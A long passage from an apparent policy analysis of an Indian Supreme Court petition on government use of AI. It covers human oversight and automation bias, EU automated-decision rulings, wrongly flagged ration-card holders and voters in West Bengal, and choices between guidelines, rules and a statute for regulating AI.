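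The qualifier would be easier to defend if it exempted departments from a bias audit for a particular group but not from accuracy testing. A department that can't tell how often its software wrongly marks people as ineligible has no basis for acting on the results. It could test the software on past cases with known outcomes, then on live cases without affecting the applicants, and use it to stop benefits only when the error rates are acceptable. Where officials can't measure bias because they lack group data, they could publish that fact, say how they will get the data, and set a date for the audit. The qualifier is hardest to justify for police facial recognition, because a force can test its software on paid volunteers from different regions before using it on protesters.

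## Human oversight, reasons and remedies

Even carefully audited systems make mistakes, so Goswami also wanted officials to catch and correct them. His expert committee was to require "human-in-the-loop oversight" of all high-risk government AI, Shrivastava reports, so that an official would decide before the output took effect. If software listed a pensioner as dead, for example, an officer would have to investigate and sign an order before the payments stopped.

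In after-the-fact review, the payments stop automatically and an official later checks the case or a sample of cases. An appeal also comes after the payments stop, but the pensioner has to start it, and someone who did not make the original decision hears it. Both can correct the record, but by then a living pensioner may have had no income for months. Appeals also don't help people who don't know they can appeal.

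### What makes a review meaningful

An official's signature proves little by itself. For a review to be meaningful, the official needs at least the following:

- Authority to overrule the software without a superior's permission, and without more paperwork than agreeing with it takes. Samagra Vedika failed here, because officials had to give reasons only when they disagreed.
- Enough time to read the file and, in doubtful cases, make a phone call or a visit.
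- Information that does not come from the software. An officer who sees only a risk score can't check it.
- A record of how often officials overrule the system, and why.

The record is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

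A low override rate may mean that the software is usually right, so the record has to be read together with an accuracy audit. If a program flags 10,000 families and an audit finds that 80% of the flags are correct, about 2,000 families have been wrongly flagged. Officials who overruled the program as rarely as the Polish clerks did would correct at most 58 of those errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. It is central to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 critique by the American researcher Ben Green. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed software and let agencies blame the person using it. Green proposes that agencies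 show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

Later experiments support Green's worry about oversight, though not always for the reason he gave. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers after seeing a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more than the expert in all three experiments, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. In the second experiment, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern,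 perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had just brought down the Dutch government.

This is evidence against a special trust in machines, but it doesn't show that officials catch a machine's errors. An official who defers to software only as much as to a colleague may still defer too much. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether people catch such errors in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission. They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending choices with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

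Those were simulations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a court saw a risk assessment in nearly 1,900 real bail cases. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the assessment did not make the court's decisions more accurate. The assessment's own recommendations were generally worse than the court's decisions, whether or not the court had seen it.

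Whether human oversight works depends on the office, and a department can test it. Airports insert fictitious images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A food department could likewise put known false matches in its officers' queues. If officers approve most of them, the department does not have effective human oversight.

### When a score is already the decision

Governments often reply that their software only advises. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score but wouldn't say how it had weighed her data, calling that a trade secret.

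EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. SCHUFA, the credit bureau, argued that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau, which could, would have no duty to.

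Indian governments divide the work similarly when a vendor matches the records and a food department cancels the cards. The ruling gives no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the software isn't conclusive, since officers might check every flag thoroughly and find most of them right. It would be better to ask what officers looked at besides the flag, because if they looked at nothing else, the software made the decision.

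In February 2025 the same court explained what a person can demand to know about such a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the claim against her rights.

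Neither ruling binds Indian judges, and the DPDP Act has no comparable right concerning automated decisions, so an Indian court would have to start from the constitutional duty to give reasons. But the Austrian ruling shows that an explanation can be useful without revealing source code, and its treatment of trade secrets would suit disputes with vendors such as Posidex.

### A family removed from the ration list

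Suppose that software marks a family of five as ineligible for rations. Sunita Devi is a domestic worker, and her husband, Ramesh Kumar, sells vegetables from a handcart. The family receives 25 kilograms of free grain a month, five for each person. The software has matched Ramesh, with a score of 0.91, to a different Ramesh Kumar in the same district who owns a car.

The first of the petition's remaining safeguards is a named officer, such as the local food inspector, who answers for the final decision. Sunita does not have to prove anything at this stage. The inspector must have evidence that her husband owns the car, and the score shows only that two records look alike. But naming an officer can backfire if the inspector gets 500 flags a day and has no access to the vehicle registry. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person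 who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

The next safeguard is notice, with reasons, before the state acts. The notice should state, in a language Sunita can read, that software has linked her husband to a car, which car, which rule makes car owners ineligible, and how and by when to answer. She would learn nothing from "ineligible according to the system". The registration number is essential because it lets her find out whose car it is. The grain should continue until the inspector decides.

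The state made the allegation and has the registry, so it should have to prove the link. Sunita should only have to deny it and supply what she has, such as her husband's date of birth, because it is very hard to prove that one does not own a car. But Telangana made families prove their eligibility after they had lost their cards. Asking the family for proof is fairer when only they know the facts, for example about undeclared income, but the state should first show some ground for suspicion.

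In the review, an officer compares the date of birth and address in the registry with Ramesh's and visits the home if there is still doubt. Ideally, this officer is not the official who approved the notice. The state should have to show that Ramesh more likely than not owns the car. If the officer decides against the family, the order must explain why the officer rejected their answer.

A grievance channel is meant to catch failures that such a review can miss. Suppose the notice went to an old address and Sunita learned of the cancellation from the ration dealer. The National Food Security Act, 2013, already requires states to have a grievance officer in each district and a food commission to hear appeals against that officer's decisions, so this safeguard exists at least in law. Sunita should have to show only that her grain stopped. The department should then have to produce its file and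 proof that it delivered the notice, and restore the card at once if it can't. It should also look for other families the software has linked to the wrong Ramesh Kumar.

The last safeguard is to restore what the family lost. If the mistake lasted five months, the family has missed 125 kilograms of grain, and reactivating the card from today does not make up for that. Section 8 of the 2013 Act provides a cash allowance when a state fails to supply people entitled to grain. This family met the conditions throughout and only the record was wrong, which answers a state that might object that a family off the list was not entitled. The department's own records show how much grain the family missed, so Sunita would need evidence only for further losses, such as interest on a loan she took out to buy food. The department must also delete the false link, or the next monthly check may remove the family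 again.

### The flagged voters of West Bengal

The largest Indian test of these safeguards was a revision of West Bengal's voter list before the state election in April 2026. In this Special Intensive Revision (SIR), the Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, compared current voters with the list from the previous such revision, in 2002. Goswami's prayer D would not have covered the Commission's software, because the prayer's four fields did not include elections and the Commission is not a ministry.

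The Reporters' Collective's *ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal*, an investigation based on internal data and interviews with officials, describes how the software worked. The Commission digitised the 2002 lists, most of which were in Bengali, and used computers to turn them into English. Other software then compared them with what voters had declared about themselves or their older relatives. At first it looked for people with no link to the 2002 lists, but this flagged only about 3% of the electorate. The Commission then had it search for "logical discrepancies" among voters who had a link.

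The Supreme Court of India's first order in *Mostari Banu Versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), dated 19 January, lists some of these discrepancies, including a father's name that did not match, an implausible age gap between a voter and a parent or grandparent, and more than six children linked to one person. About 14 million people had received notices, about 13.6 million of them in this category.

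Many of the flags had innocent explanations. Members of the Oraon tribal community commonly spell one surname "Xalxo" in English, but the software turned the Bengali spelling into "Khalkho". It also flagged people who had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md". The Reporters' Collective found the most flags in districts with large Muslim populations, which fits the spelling explanation but doesn't prove that the Commission intended the disparity.

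The Commission told the Court that no notices were automated and that registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". Two of those officers told the journalists that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day. If four people shared 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they had less than half a minute for each. A senior election official conceded that it was nearly impossible to weed out minor cases. The registration officers had legal authority but little time. A booth-level officer, who checks voters locally, did not want to risk skipping anyone.

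#### What the Court required

The January order required officials to display the flagged names in village council buildings, block offices and city ward offices. Voters got ten more days to submit documents and could have a hearing, in person or through a representative such as a political party's local agent. Officials had to certify that they had received the documents and held the hearing. On 9 February the Supreme Court added that only the registration officers could make the final decision, with Commission observers assisting. The officers also had to consider written objections from people who did not attend.

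Neither order expressly required officials to tell each voter what the discrepancy was. Senior counsel Shyam Divan had argued on 4 February that a reason must accompany the flag, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice on Mamata Banerjee's plea*. Without a reason, a voter might bring the wrong document to a hearing, such as a birth certificate when the discrepancy is in the spelling of a surname.

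By 20 February the state government and the Commission also disagreed about whether the officers were senior enough. The Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between the two and, with both sides' agreement, assigned the pending claims to serving and former judicial officers. On 10 March the Court provided for appeals to former High Court judges, at the Commission's expense, and ruled out appeals to administrators. On 1 April it asked the 19 new tribunals to examine the full record, tell the parties the reasons for the original decision, and give them a fair hearing.

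The judicial officers decided more than six million objections by the first week of April. Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals For Voter Revision* reports a pace of 175,000 to 200,000 a day. If there were still only about 700 officers, as in early March, each was deciding at least 250 cases a day, or about one every two minutes over a ten-hour day. Judges are independent of the Commission and used to weighing documents, but two minutes is very little time to decide whether someone may vote.

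#### How reliable were the decisions?

Figures from the two stages seem to conflict. According to *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (Roy, 2026), the Commission told the Court that the judicial officers had rejected 47% of the cases, which would suggest that many of the flags were justified. But *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports official data showing that 75,443 of the appeals decided by 7 August, or 91%, ended with the voter on the list.

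Neither figure is an error rate. A voter could lose at the first stage for lack of an old document, even if they had the right to vote. The tribunals had decided only 82,782 of about 3.8 million appeals, and those they heard first may have been unusually strong. Some appeals also challenged a voter's inclusion rather than exclusion, and the published totals don't separate the two kinds. Still, so many successful appeals would be surprising if the first decisions had been sound.

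Nobody seems sure how many deleted voters appealed. In August, counsel told the Court that deleted voters had filed only 700,000 of the appeals and that the Commission and other objectors had filed the rest (Jain, 2026, *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion*). In November, the Court heard that deleted voters had filed 2.2 million (Roy, *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*). New appeals can't explain the difference, because the total had not changed.

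#### A vote cannot be given back

The tribunals opened on 13 April, ten days before polling began. That day the Supreme Court of India ordered the Commission to restore anyone who won an appeal by 21 or 27 April, depending on the polling date, but refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. It reasoned that objectors could otherwise demand that voters on the list be barred from voting while cases against them were pending. It also held that a judicial officer's finding displaced the presumption that an existing entry on the list was correct.

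The first point wrongly treats two mistakes as equal. One ineligible vote among thousands rarely changes a result, but an eligible person who is turned away loses the whole right for that election. Justice Bagchi seemed to accept a similar view in August, when he said exclusion needed priority because it amounted to "denuding a voting right", according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC directs ECI to disclose status of pending appeals*. The Court's order that the tribunals hear deleted voters first came only on 23 November, nearly seven months after the election.

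A 75-year-old advocate who had appealed on 27 March was among those still waiting. In June the Court remarked that he seemed to be a genuine citizen and told the tribunal to hear his appeal out of turn (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Says Advocate Deleted From Roll Seemed To Be Genuine Citizen*). People without his connections to the courts were less likely to get such an order.

The tribunals can put people back on the list, but they can't restore a missed vote. A lawyer for a member of the Trinamool Congress, which lost the election, told the judges that in 31 constituencies more voters had been deleted than the winner's margin. "Can the Court direct fresh elections?" the Chief Justice asked. A ration department can pay for missing grain, but no comparable remedy exists for a missed vote, so the hearing had to work before the voter was deleted.

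The deletions may have affected rations too. Counsel alleged that the state was cutting deleted voters off from welfare. In August the judges called this a separate matter for the Calcutta High Court, according to Outlook India's *SC asks tribunals to speed up disposal of voter appeals*. By November they wanted the state's answer, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran. If the allegation is true, a family could have lost its rations in one database because of a spelling difference in another, and a full remedy would have to restore both the rations and the vote.

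The Court did all this without deciding whether the flagging was lawful. In October it said it had allowed the category only as an interim arrangement (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). The Chief Justice and Justice Bagchi, who thought AI policy too technical for them in Goswami's case, had by then spent months ordering notice, hearings, reasons and appeals for people whom software had flagged. They didn't need expertise in name matching to do this, and they had real voters before them and an election date.

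### The cost of hearing everyone

Review on this scale is slow and takes up a lot of judges' time, as West Bengal shows. In February, 250 judges faced an estimated 80 days of work, and the courts cancelled judicial officers' leave and moved urgent cases elsewhere. From 13 April to 7 August, the tribunals decided about 714 appeals a day. At that rate, the remaining 3.7 million would take more than 14 years, and even the 2.2 million attributed to deleted voters would take more than eight.

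But much of this burden came from the flags, and the Commission could have avoided it. A booth-level officer told The Reporters' Collective that half of the people summoned in his area would not have needed to attend if he had been allowed to check the list first. The Commission could have tested its filters on a thousand voters, had local staff check each flag, and dropped any filter that was mostly wrong. Instead it kept adding filters during the hearings. *SC flags mechanical SIR notices in Delhi* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that, later that year, judges also raised concerns about machine-generated notices in Delhi's revision.

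Skipping the hearings would have shifted the burden to the people wrongly removed. Even with the hearings, voters bore much of it. If each of the 13.6 million lost half a day to a hearing, together they lost 6.8 million days, many of them unpaid.

Delay also matters less when people stay on the list until their review is finished. If an ineligible family of five stays on the ration list during a two-month review, the state loses 50 kilograms of grain. This works less well for elections, because a voter list has to close on a fixed date and ineligible voters can affect a close race. Election reviews should therefore start earlier. The Commission was still changing its software weeks before it was due to publish the final list.

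The objection is correct that officials can't examine every output, but they don't need to. A program that finds a family eligible could approve the card at once, with spot checks afterwards, since a mistaken approval would lose the state some grain but wouldn't harm the family. Officials could then spend their time on cases where the software would take something away.

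## What the order requires of the government, and what it has done since

The judges left Goswami's suggestions for the government to consider, so adopting any of these safeguards is now mainly up to the government. Indian courts close many cases by telling an authority to "consider" something, and the Supreme Court has explained what the word means.

### What "consider" means

The main explanation is in the Supreme Court of India's *A.P.S.R.T.C. & Ors vs G. Srinivas Reddy & Ors* (2006), a case about people who cleaned buses and bus stations in Andhra Pradesh. In 1991 they asked the High Court to make the state transport corporation employ them. The court did not examine the merits of their claims. It told the corporation to consider them but set no deadline. A manager asked the local depot for information in 1992, and then nothing happened. The cleaners sued again in 1997, and in March 1998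 the court repeated the instruction with a three-month deadline. Thirteen months later the corporation rejected the claim of one cleaner, who had admitted that he worked for a contractor. A third case reached the Supreme Court, which held that the corporation had been entitled to refuse.

The judges said that an authority told to consider a case must "apply its mind to the facts and circumstances" and then decide according to law. The authority must follow any findings the court has made, but it is free to decide either way if the court has expressed no view. The bench that heard Goswami's plea expressed no opinion on the merits, so the Centre may accept all, some or none of his suggestions.

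The duty is even weaker in Goswami's case than in the cleaners'. The cleaners relied on a 1988 circular that set out who qualified for a job, so a court could check the corporation's decision against it. No law specifies which AI safeguards the Centre must adopt. An official could probably satisfy the instruction by reading Goswami's representation, recording why the Centre prefers its own plans, and sending him a one-page reply.

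The reply need not address the merits. In *C. Jacob versus Director of Geology & Mining & Anr* (2008), the Supreme Court dismissed the case of a former government employee who had lost his job in 1982 and wrote to his department about it eighteen years later. The Court said that a department may reject an old claim simply because it is old, and may answer a request about another department's work by saying that the matter belongs to that department. Goswami's complaint is not out of date, since the systems are in use. But MeitY could fairly reply that police cameras are a matter for the home ministry and ration software for the states.

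The judges in *Srinivas Reddy* also criticised courts that use the instruction too readily. They wrote that neither pressure of work nor the complexity of an issue justifies sending a matter back to an authority when the court ought to decide it. The Chief Justice's remark that AI is "highly technical" sounds very much like an appeal to complexity, although the *Srinivas Reddy* judges were writing about High Courts, and Goswami's bench had a second reason, that policy belongs to the government.

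### "Direct" or "giving liberty"

The judges may not have given the Centre even this limited duty. Reports of the order differ. LiveLaw (2026), reporting live from the courtroom, quoted them as saying "we direct the respondents to consider the representation". Shrivastava wrote that evening that they disposed of the case "giving liberty to the respondents to consider the suggestions". The news agency report in Deccan Chronicle says they "asked" the authorities to do so.

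Only the signed order can settle what the court required of the government, and no copy has been found. SCC Online's *Signed order alone is final and binding* describes a May 2026 Supreme Court ruling about land allotted to a port company in the Adani group. The judges had dictated an order in court, but the signed version they later uploaded left out a phrase that preserved the status quo. They held that only the signed version was binding, and that dictation is often just a skeletal draft. Goswami's own bench made a similar point in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Oral pronouncement not final until judgment is signed*.

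Shrivastava's version is probably closer to the signed text. It is longer, appears in quotation marks and came out nearly eight hours after the running report, which reads like a summary typed while the judges were speaking. The signed order may still differ from both.

The difference between "liberty" and a direction matters if the Centre does nothing. Liberty to consider suggestions only permits what the Centre was already free to do, so doing nothing would not disobey the order. A direction creates a duty, and someone who deliberately ignores it risks punishment for contempt of court. The Supreme Court of India's *Israr Ahmed Khan v. Amarnath Prasad* (2026) confirms that this risk extends to officials who were not parties to the case but knowingly obstruct the order. However, the court hearing a contempt case decides only whether someone wilfully disobeyed a specific direction, and it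 can't add to the original order.

Even a direction would be hard to enforce here, because none of the reports mentions a deadline. An official could always say that the Centre was still considering the matter. In *Srinivas Reddy*, the judges warned that without a time limit such a direction becomes "virtually infructuous", or practically useless, if the authority doesn't act. The petitioner then has to bring a new case or ask the court to set a date. Asking for a date has since become harder, because under the ruling that SCC Online describes, the Supreme Court accepts applications in a closed case only to correct clerical or arithmetical errors, or where later events have made the order impossible to carry out.

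No reply to Goswami's representation has been found. Ministries seldom publish such letters, so one may exist.

### What Goswami and others can still do

Goswami may supplement his representation, but he might do better to write separately to each ministry about systems it is known to use, because a ministry can't pass a question about its own software to another ministry. He could also use the Right to Information Act to ask what officials did with his February letter and request their file notes.

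Goswami could also take the petition to a High Court. Article 226 of the Constitution lets High Courts issue writs to enforce fundamental rights and for other purposes, so their power is wider than the Supreme Court's under Article 32. The August order would not prevent such a case, since the judges did not rule on the merits. But a High Court would probably notice the Chief Justice's remark about policy and send Goswami back to the same ministries.

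If the Centre rejects the suggestions, Goswami can challenge the rejection. SCC Online cites *J.S. Parihar v. Ganpat Duggar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a government decision taken on a court's directions creates a new cause of action, or ground for suing. He would have to show that the decision was unlawful, for example because nobody had read the representation, and not just that his policy was better. If the Centre never replies, he can return to the Supreme Court and argue that the time for leaving the matter to the government has passed.

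The best prospect is a new case brought by someone a system has harmed. If a pensioner's payments stopped after a false match, the judges could order notice and a hearing under existing law, as they did for bank borrowers, without having to make policy. Each such case would test only one system, and governments could keep using the others until someone found out about them and sued.

### The Centre's change of mind on an AI law

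The Centre had begun to change its position before the hearing. In November 2025 MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines and said that India did not need a standalone AI law. The guidelines are voluntary, and they recommend human oversight and the reporting of AI incidents. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) lists their seven principles as trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety, resilience and sustainability.

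As recently as December 2025, the Centre preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. On 11 June 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Press Trust of India that India needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, points out that this seemed to contradict the Centre's earlier position. On 9 July, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said officials would consult interested groups and begin drafting, according to Nadkarni's next column.

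Krishnan announced this five weeks before the Court disposed of Goswami's petition. The judges could have cited the announcement as a reason for leaving the matter to the government, as they had with MeitY's draft rules on AI-generated content in Aarati Sah's case, but no report of the hearing mentions it. The promised law also can't be credited to the order, because it was announced first.

Krishnan also said that ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions on where and how to apply AI. Many of these may never be adopted, and nobody has said how many concern welfare or policing. But prayer D was for a list of the systems that ministries propose to use, and the Centre could evidently start one from these suggestions.

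On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for the regulations. On 23 October the minister said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that public consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) and the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The paper was about four weeks late on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

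Four weeks is not long for a government paper, and the ministry's reason is plausible, since recent AI advances in cryptography have alarmed several governments. But the Centre has also missed a longer deadline on AI. Its committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared it.

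The Centre has been quicker to set up institutions. In April 2026 it created the AI Governance and Economic Group, which coordinates AI policy across ministries and regulators with the help of an expert committee. Goswami had wanted a committee that would write binding rules. The Centre is also funding thirteen research projects on subjects such as bias and explainability. These may produce useful tools for auditors, but no department has to use them.

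### Do existing rules bind the State?

The DPDP Act applies to government bodies as well as companies, but most of its duties are not yet in force. Nadkarni says it takes full effect on 13 May 2027.

An organisation normally needs a person's consent to process personal data under the Act. Section 7 makes an exception when the State provides a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. Officials can then use data without fresh consent if the person has agreed to such use before, or if the data come from a government database that the Centre has approved for the purpose by notification. The 2025 Rules require officials to use only the data they need, make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, and tell people whom to contact with questions.

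These standards are the closest that Indian data protection law comes to Goswami's safeguards for welfare. A department that linked a rickshaw puller to another man's car would arguably breach the accuracy standard. But the standards don't require a human decision, an explanation or a warning before officials stop a benefit. One could also argue that a power to use data to "provide or issue" a benefit does not cover taking one away, although officials would reply that they can't provide benefits properly without checking who is eligible.

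The Act's rights to see and correct personal data are worded to cover data that a person has consented to share, so a family whose vehicle record came from an approved government database may be unable to use them. If the Data Protection Board fines a Union ministry, the money goes into the central government's own funds and the family receives nothing.

Section 17 frees the State from much of the rest. It contains three exemptions that matter here:

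- The Centre can exempt any State agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security and public order.
- Anyone who processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence is free of most duties, and needs no notification from the Centre.
- The State never has to erase data merely because it no longer needs them.

The police could rely on the second exemption when they scan a protest for people with criminal records. *India's AI Policy Landscape* points out that neither the DPDP Act nor the Information Technology Act sets special limits on how the police use biometric data.

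The February 2026 amendments to the rules under the Information Technology Act made labels on deepfakes compulsory. According to Pattanaik, they were India's first binding rules specifically about AI. They impose duties on platforms, so they don't affect how a food department decides to cancel a ration card.

Banks may soon face stricter rules on AI than ministries do. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of the models they use, including AI bought from other companies. CERT-In's November guidelines on security audits do cover government bodies, but their legal force is unclear.

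### What the consultation is expected to cover

The announced themes suggest that the planned regulations may not cover government use either. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw called safety the most important point and also spoke about deepfakes and skills. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks and inclusive development. The themes do not include welfare decisions, policing or surveillance by the State. In Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), Vaishnaw says industry will have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations".

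A list of themes from a speech is weak evidence of what a paper will contain, and "safety" could cover many things. The minister also announced that the Centre will draw up a list of approved companies, and only they will be able to bid for AI projects for central and state departments. The stated purpose is to make departments use AI safely and "within defined parameters", but the minister did not say what those parameters are.

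This measure regulates who can sell software to the State, but not how officials use it. A department could buy a program that matches names well by industry standards from an approved company and still cancel cards without warning anyone. The list could do more if the Centre approved, for instance, only companies that agree to independent audits and to disclosing their systems' purpose and error rates. Departments could then no longer cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason to stay silent. However, it is unclear how the Centre would make a state government buy only from its list.

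If the consultation paper covers government use, the Centre can reasonably present the paper as its consideration of Goswami's suggestions. If it doesn't, Goswami could resubmit them in response to the consultation.

### Guidelines, rules or a statute

The judges spoke of "policy and/or regulations", which leaves the Centre a choice of legal instrument:

| | Guidelines | Rules under an existing Act | New statute |
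|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Normally none | Binding, within the limits of the Act | Binding, and can create new rights |
| Speed | Weeks or months | Months | Usually years |
| Reach over states | Voluntary, unless the Centre makes them a condition of funding | As far as the Act binds the states | Broad for data and welfare, disputed for policing |
| Reversal | The ministry can withdraw them at any time | The ministry can amend them; Parliament can annul them | Parliament must amend or repeal it |

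India's data protection law shows how long a statute can take. The Supreme Court recognised the right to privacy in August 2017, Parliament passed the DPDP Act six years later, and the Act will take full effect almost four years after that. An AI statute on the same timetable would take full effect in about 2036.

Guidelines and similar notices are much faster, but they don't last. In March 2024 MeitY told AI companies that they needed its permission to release "unreliable" models. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after the industry objected. Pattanaik uses this example to criticise rules that one ministry writes without a vote in Parliament. The criticism is slightly overstated for formal rules, because the government must lay them before Parliament, which can annul them but rarely does.

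Formal rules also need an Act that authorises them. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online posts about the Centre's business as false, partly because the rule went beyond the Information Technology Act. That Act would be an equally poor basis for rules about who loses a pension. Section 7 of the DPDP Act looks more promising, because it already requires the State to follow the Centre's standards when it processes data for benefits. The Centre could try to add notice and human review to those standards, which would also apply to state governments.

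The states run most of the systems that have caused trouble. Parliament shares power over social security with them and has already legislated on food rations and personal data. A national law on police cameras would face a stronger challenge, because policing belongs to the states. But Parliament can legislate on criminal procedure, and it used a similar power to pass the 2022 law that let the police collect biometrics.

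The Centre could also issue a binding directive to its own ministries, as Canada did. It already controls their spending through the General Financial Rules, which are executive instructions, not a statute. A similar instruction could bar them from buying AI for welfare or policing without an impact assessment and an entry in a public inventory. This would take weeks and could be done before the rest of AI policy is settled. Its main weaknesses are that it wouldn't bind the states and that citizens could not easily enforce it. The Supreme Court's AI Committee has taken a similar approach by drafting regulations for the courts. *Comments on the draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the digital rights group SFLC.in, welcomed the initiative.

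#### The case for a law

The best reason for a statute is that the government is regulating itself. A ministry that wants to save money on pensions has little reason to keep a guideline that slows it down, and it can change the guideline without asking anyone. Pattanaik argues that an AI law should hold the State to the same standard as business. The main example is the widow in Hyderabad who lost her rations and whose case no law required an official to reconsider.

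A statute would also give people something to rely on in court. In Kenya a small organisation stopped a national identity scheme because an Act required an assessment. *India's AI Policy Landscape* proposes several such provisions for India:

- legal tiers of risk, with some uses banned and compulsory audits before high-risk public systems start;
- a right to an explanation and to human review when software materially affects someone's life, liberty, livelihood or access to public services;
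- narrower exemptions for the State under the DPDP Act;
- a separate law on biometric surveillance, with judicial warrants and limits on how long the police keep data.

Without a law, the subject can easily be overlooked. The Institute for Human Rights and Business found in *India AI Summit* that exclusion from welfare was marginal or absent in more than 500 sessions at India's international AI summit in February 2026. Discussions of responsible AI there remained general and led to no concrete obligations.

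#### The case for flexible guidelines

Supporters of guidelines can point out that AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate. The European Union had to postpone its main requirements for high-risk systems before they applied. A ministry can correct a mistake in a guideline in a day, but a badly drafted definition in a statute could exclude important systems for years.

AI does different kinds of harm in different fields, and the bodies that know most about banking, medicine or telecommunications may write better rules for them than the drafters of a single law. *India's AI Policy Landscape* counts this sector-by-sector approach among the strengths of India's present policy, though it also recommends a binding framework. It describes a serious lack of expertise among public officials, especially in state and municipal governments. An Act that required thousands of assessments from people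 who can't carry them out would probably produce a lot of paperwork without making many systems safer.

A weak statute could leave people worse off than no statute. The strongest objection to facial recognition at Jantar Mantar is that no law authorises it. The DPDP Act gives the State generous exemptions in section 17, and an AI Act may well do the same. If it also permitted the police to use facial recognition "for public order", it would remove that objection and add little protection. A court could still strike down a disproportionate law, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, but people would be subject to it until then.

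These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute and watch its exemptions closely, but weaker reasons to have no statute, because the most important duties in welfare hardly depend on the technology. The duty to tell a family why its rations are about to stop, and to hear its answer first, is the same whether the official uses a spreadsheet or the most advanced model available. Parliament could put such duties in a short Act and leave thresholds, test methods and audit forms to rules that ministries can update.

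New models, MeitY's explanation for the late consultation paper, may well justify more time to think about cyber attacks and encryption, but they don't explain a delay in protecting people from software that matches names in old government records. Telangana has been using such software on ration cards since 2016.
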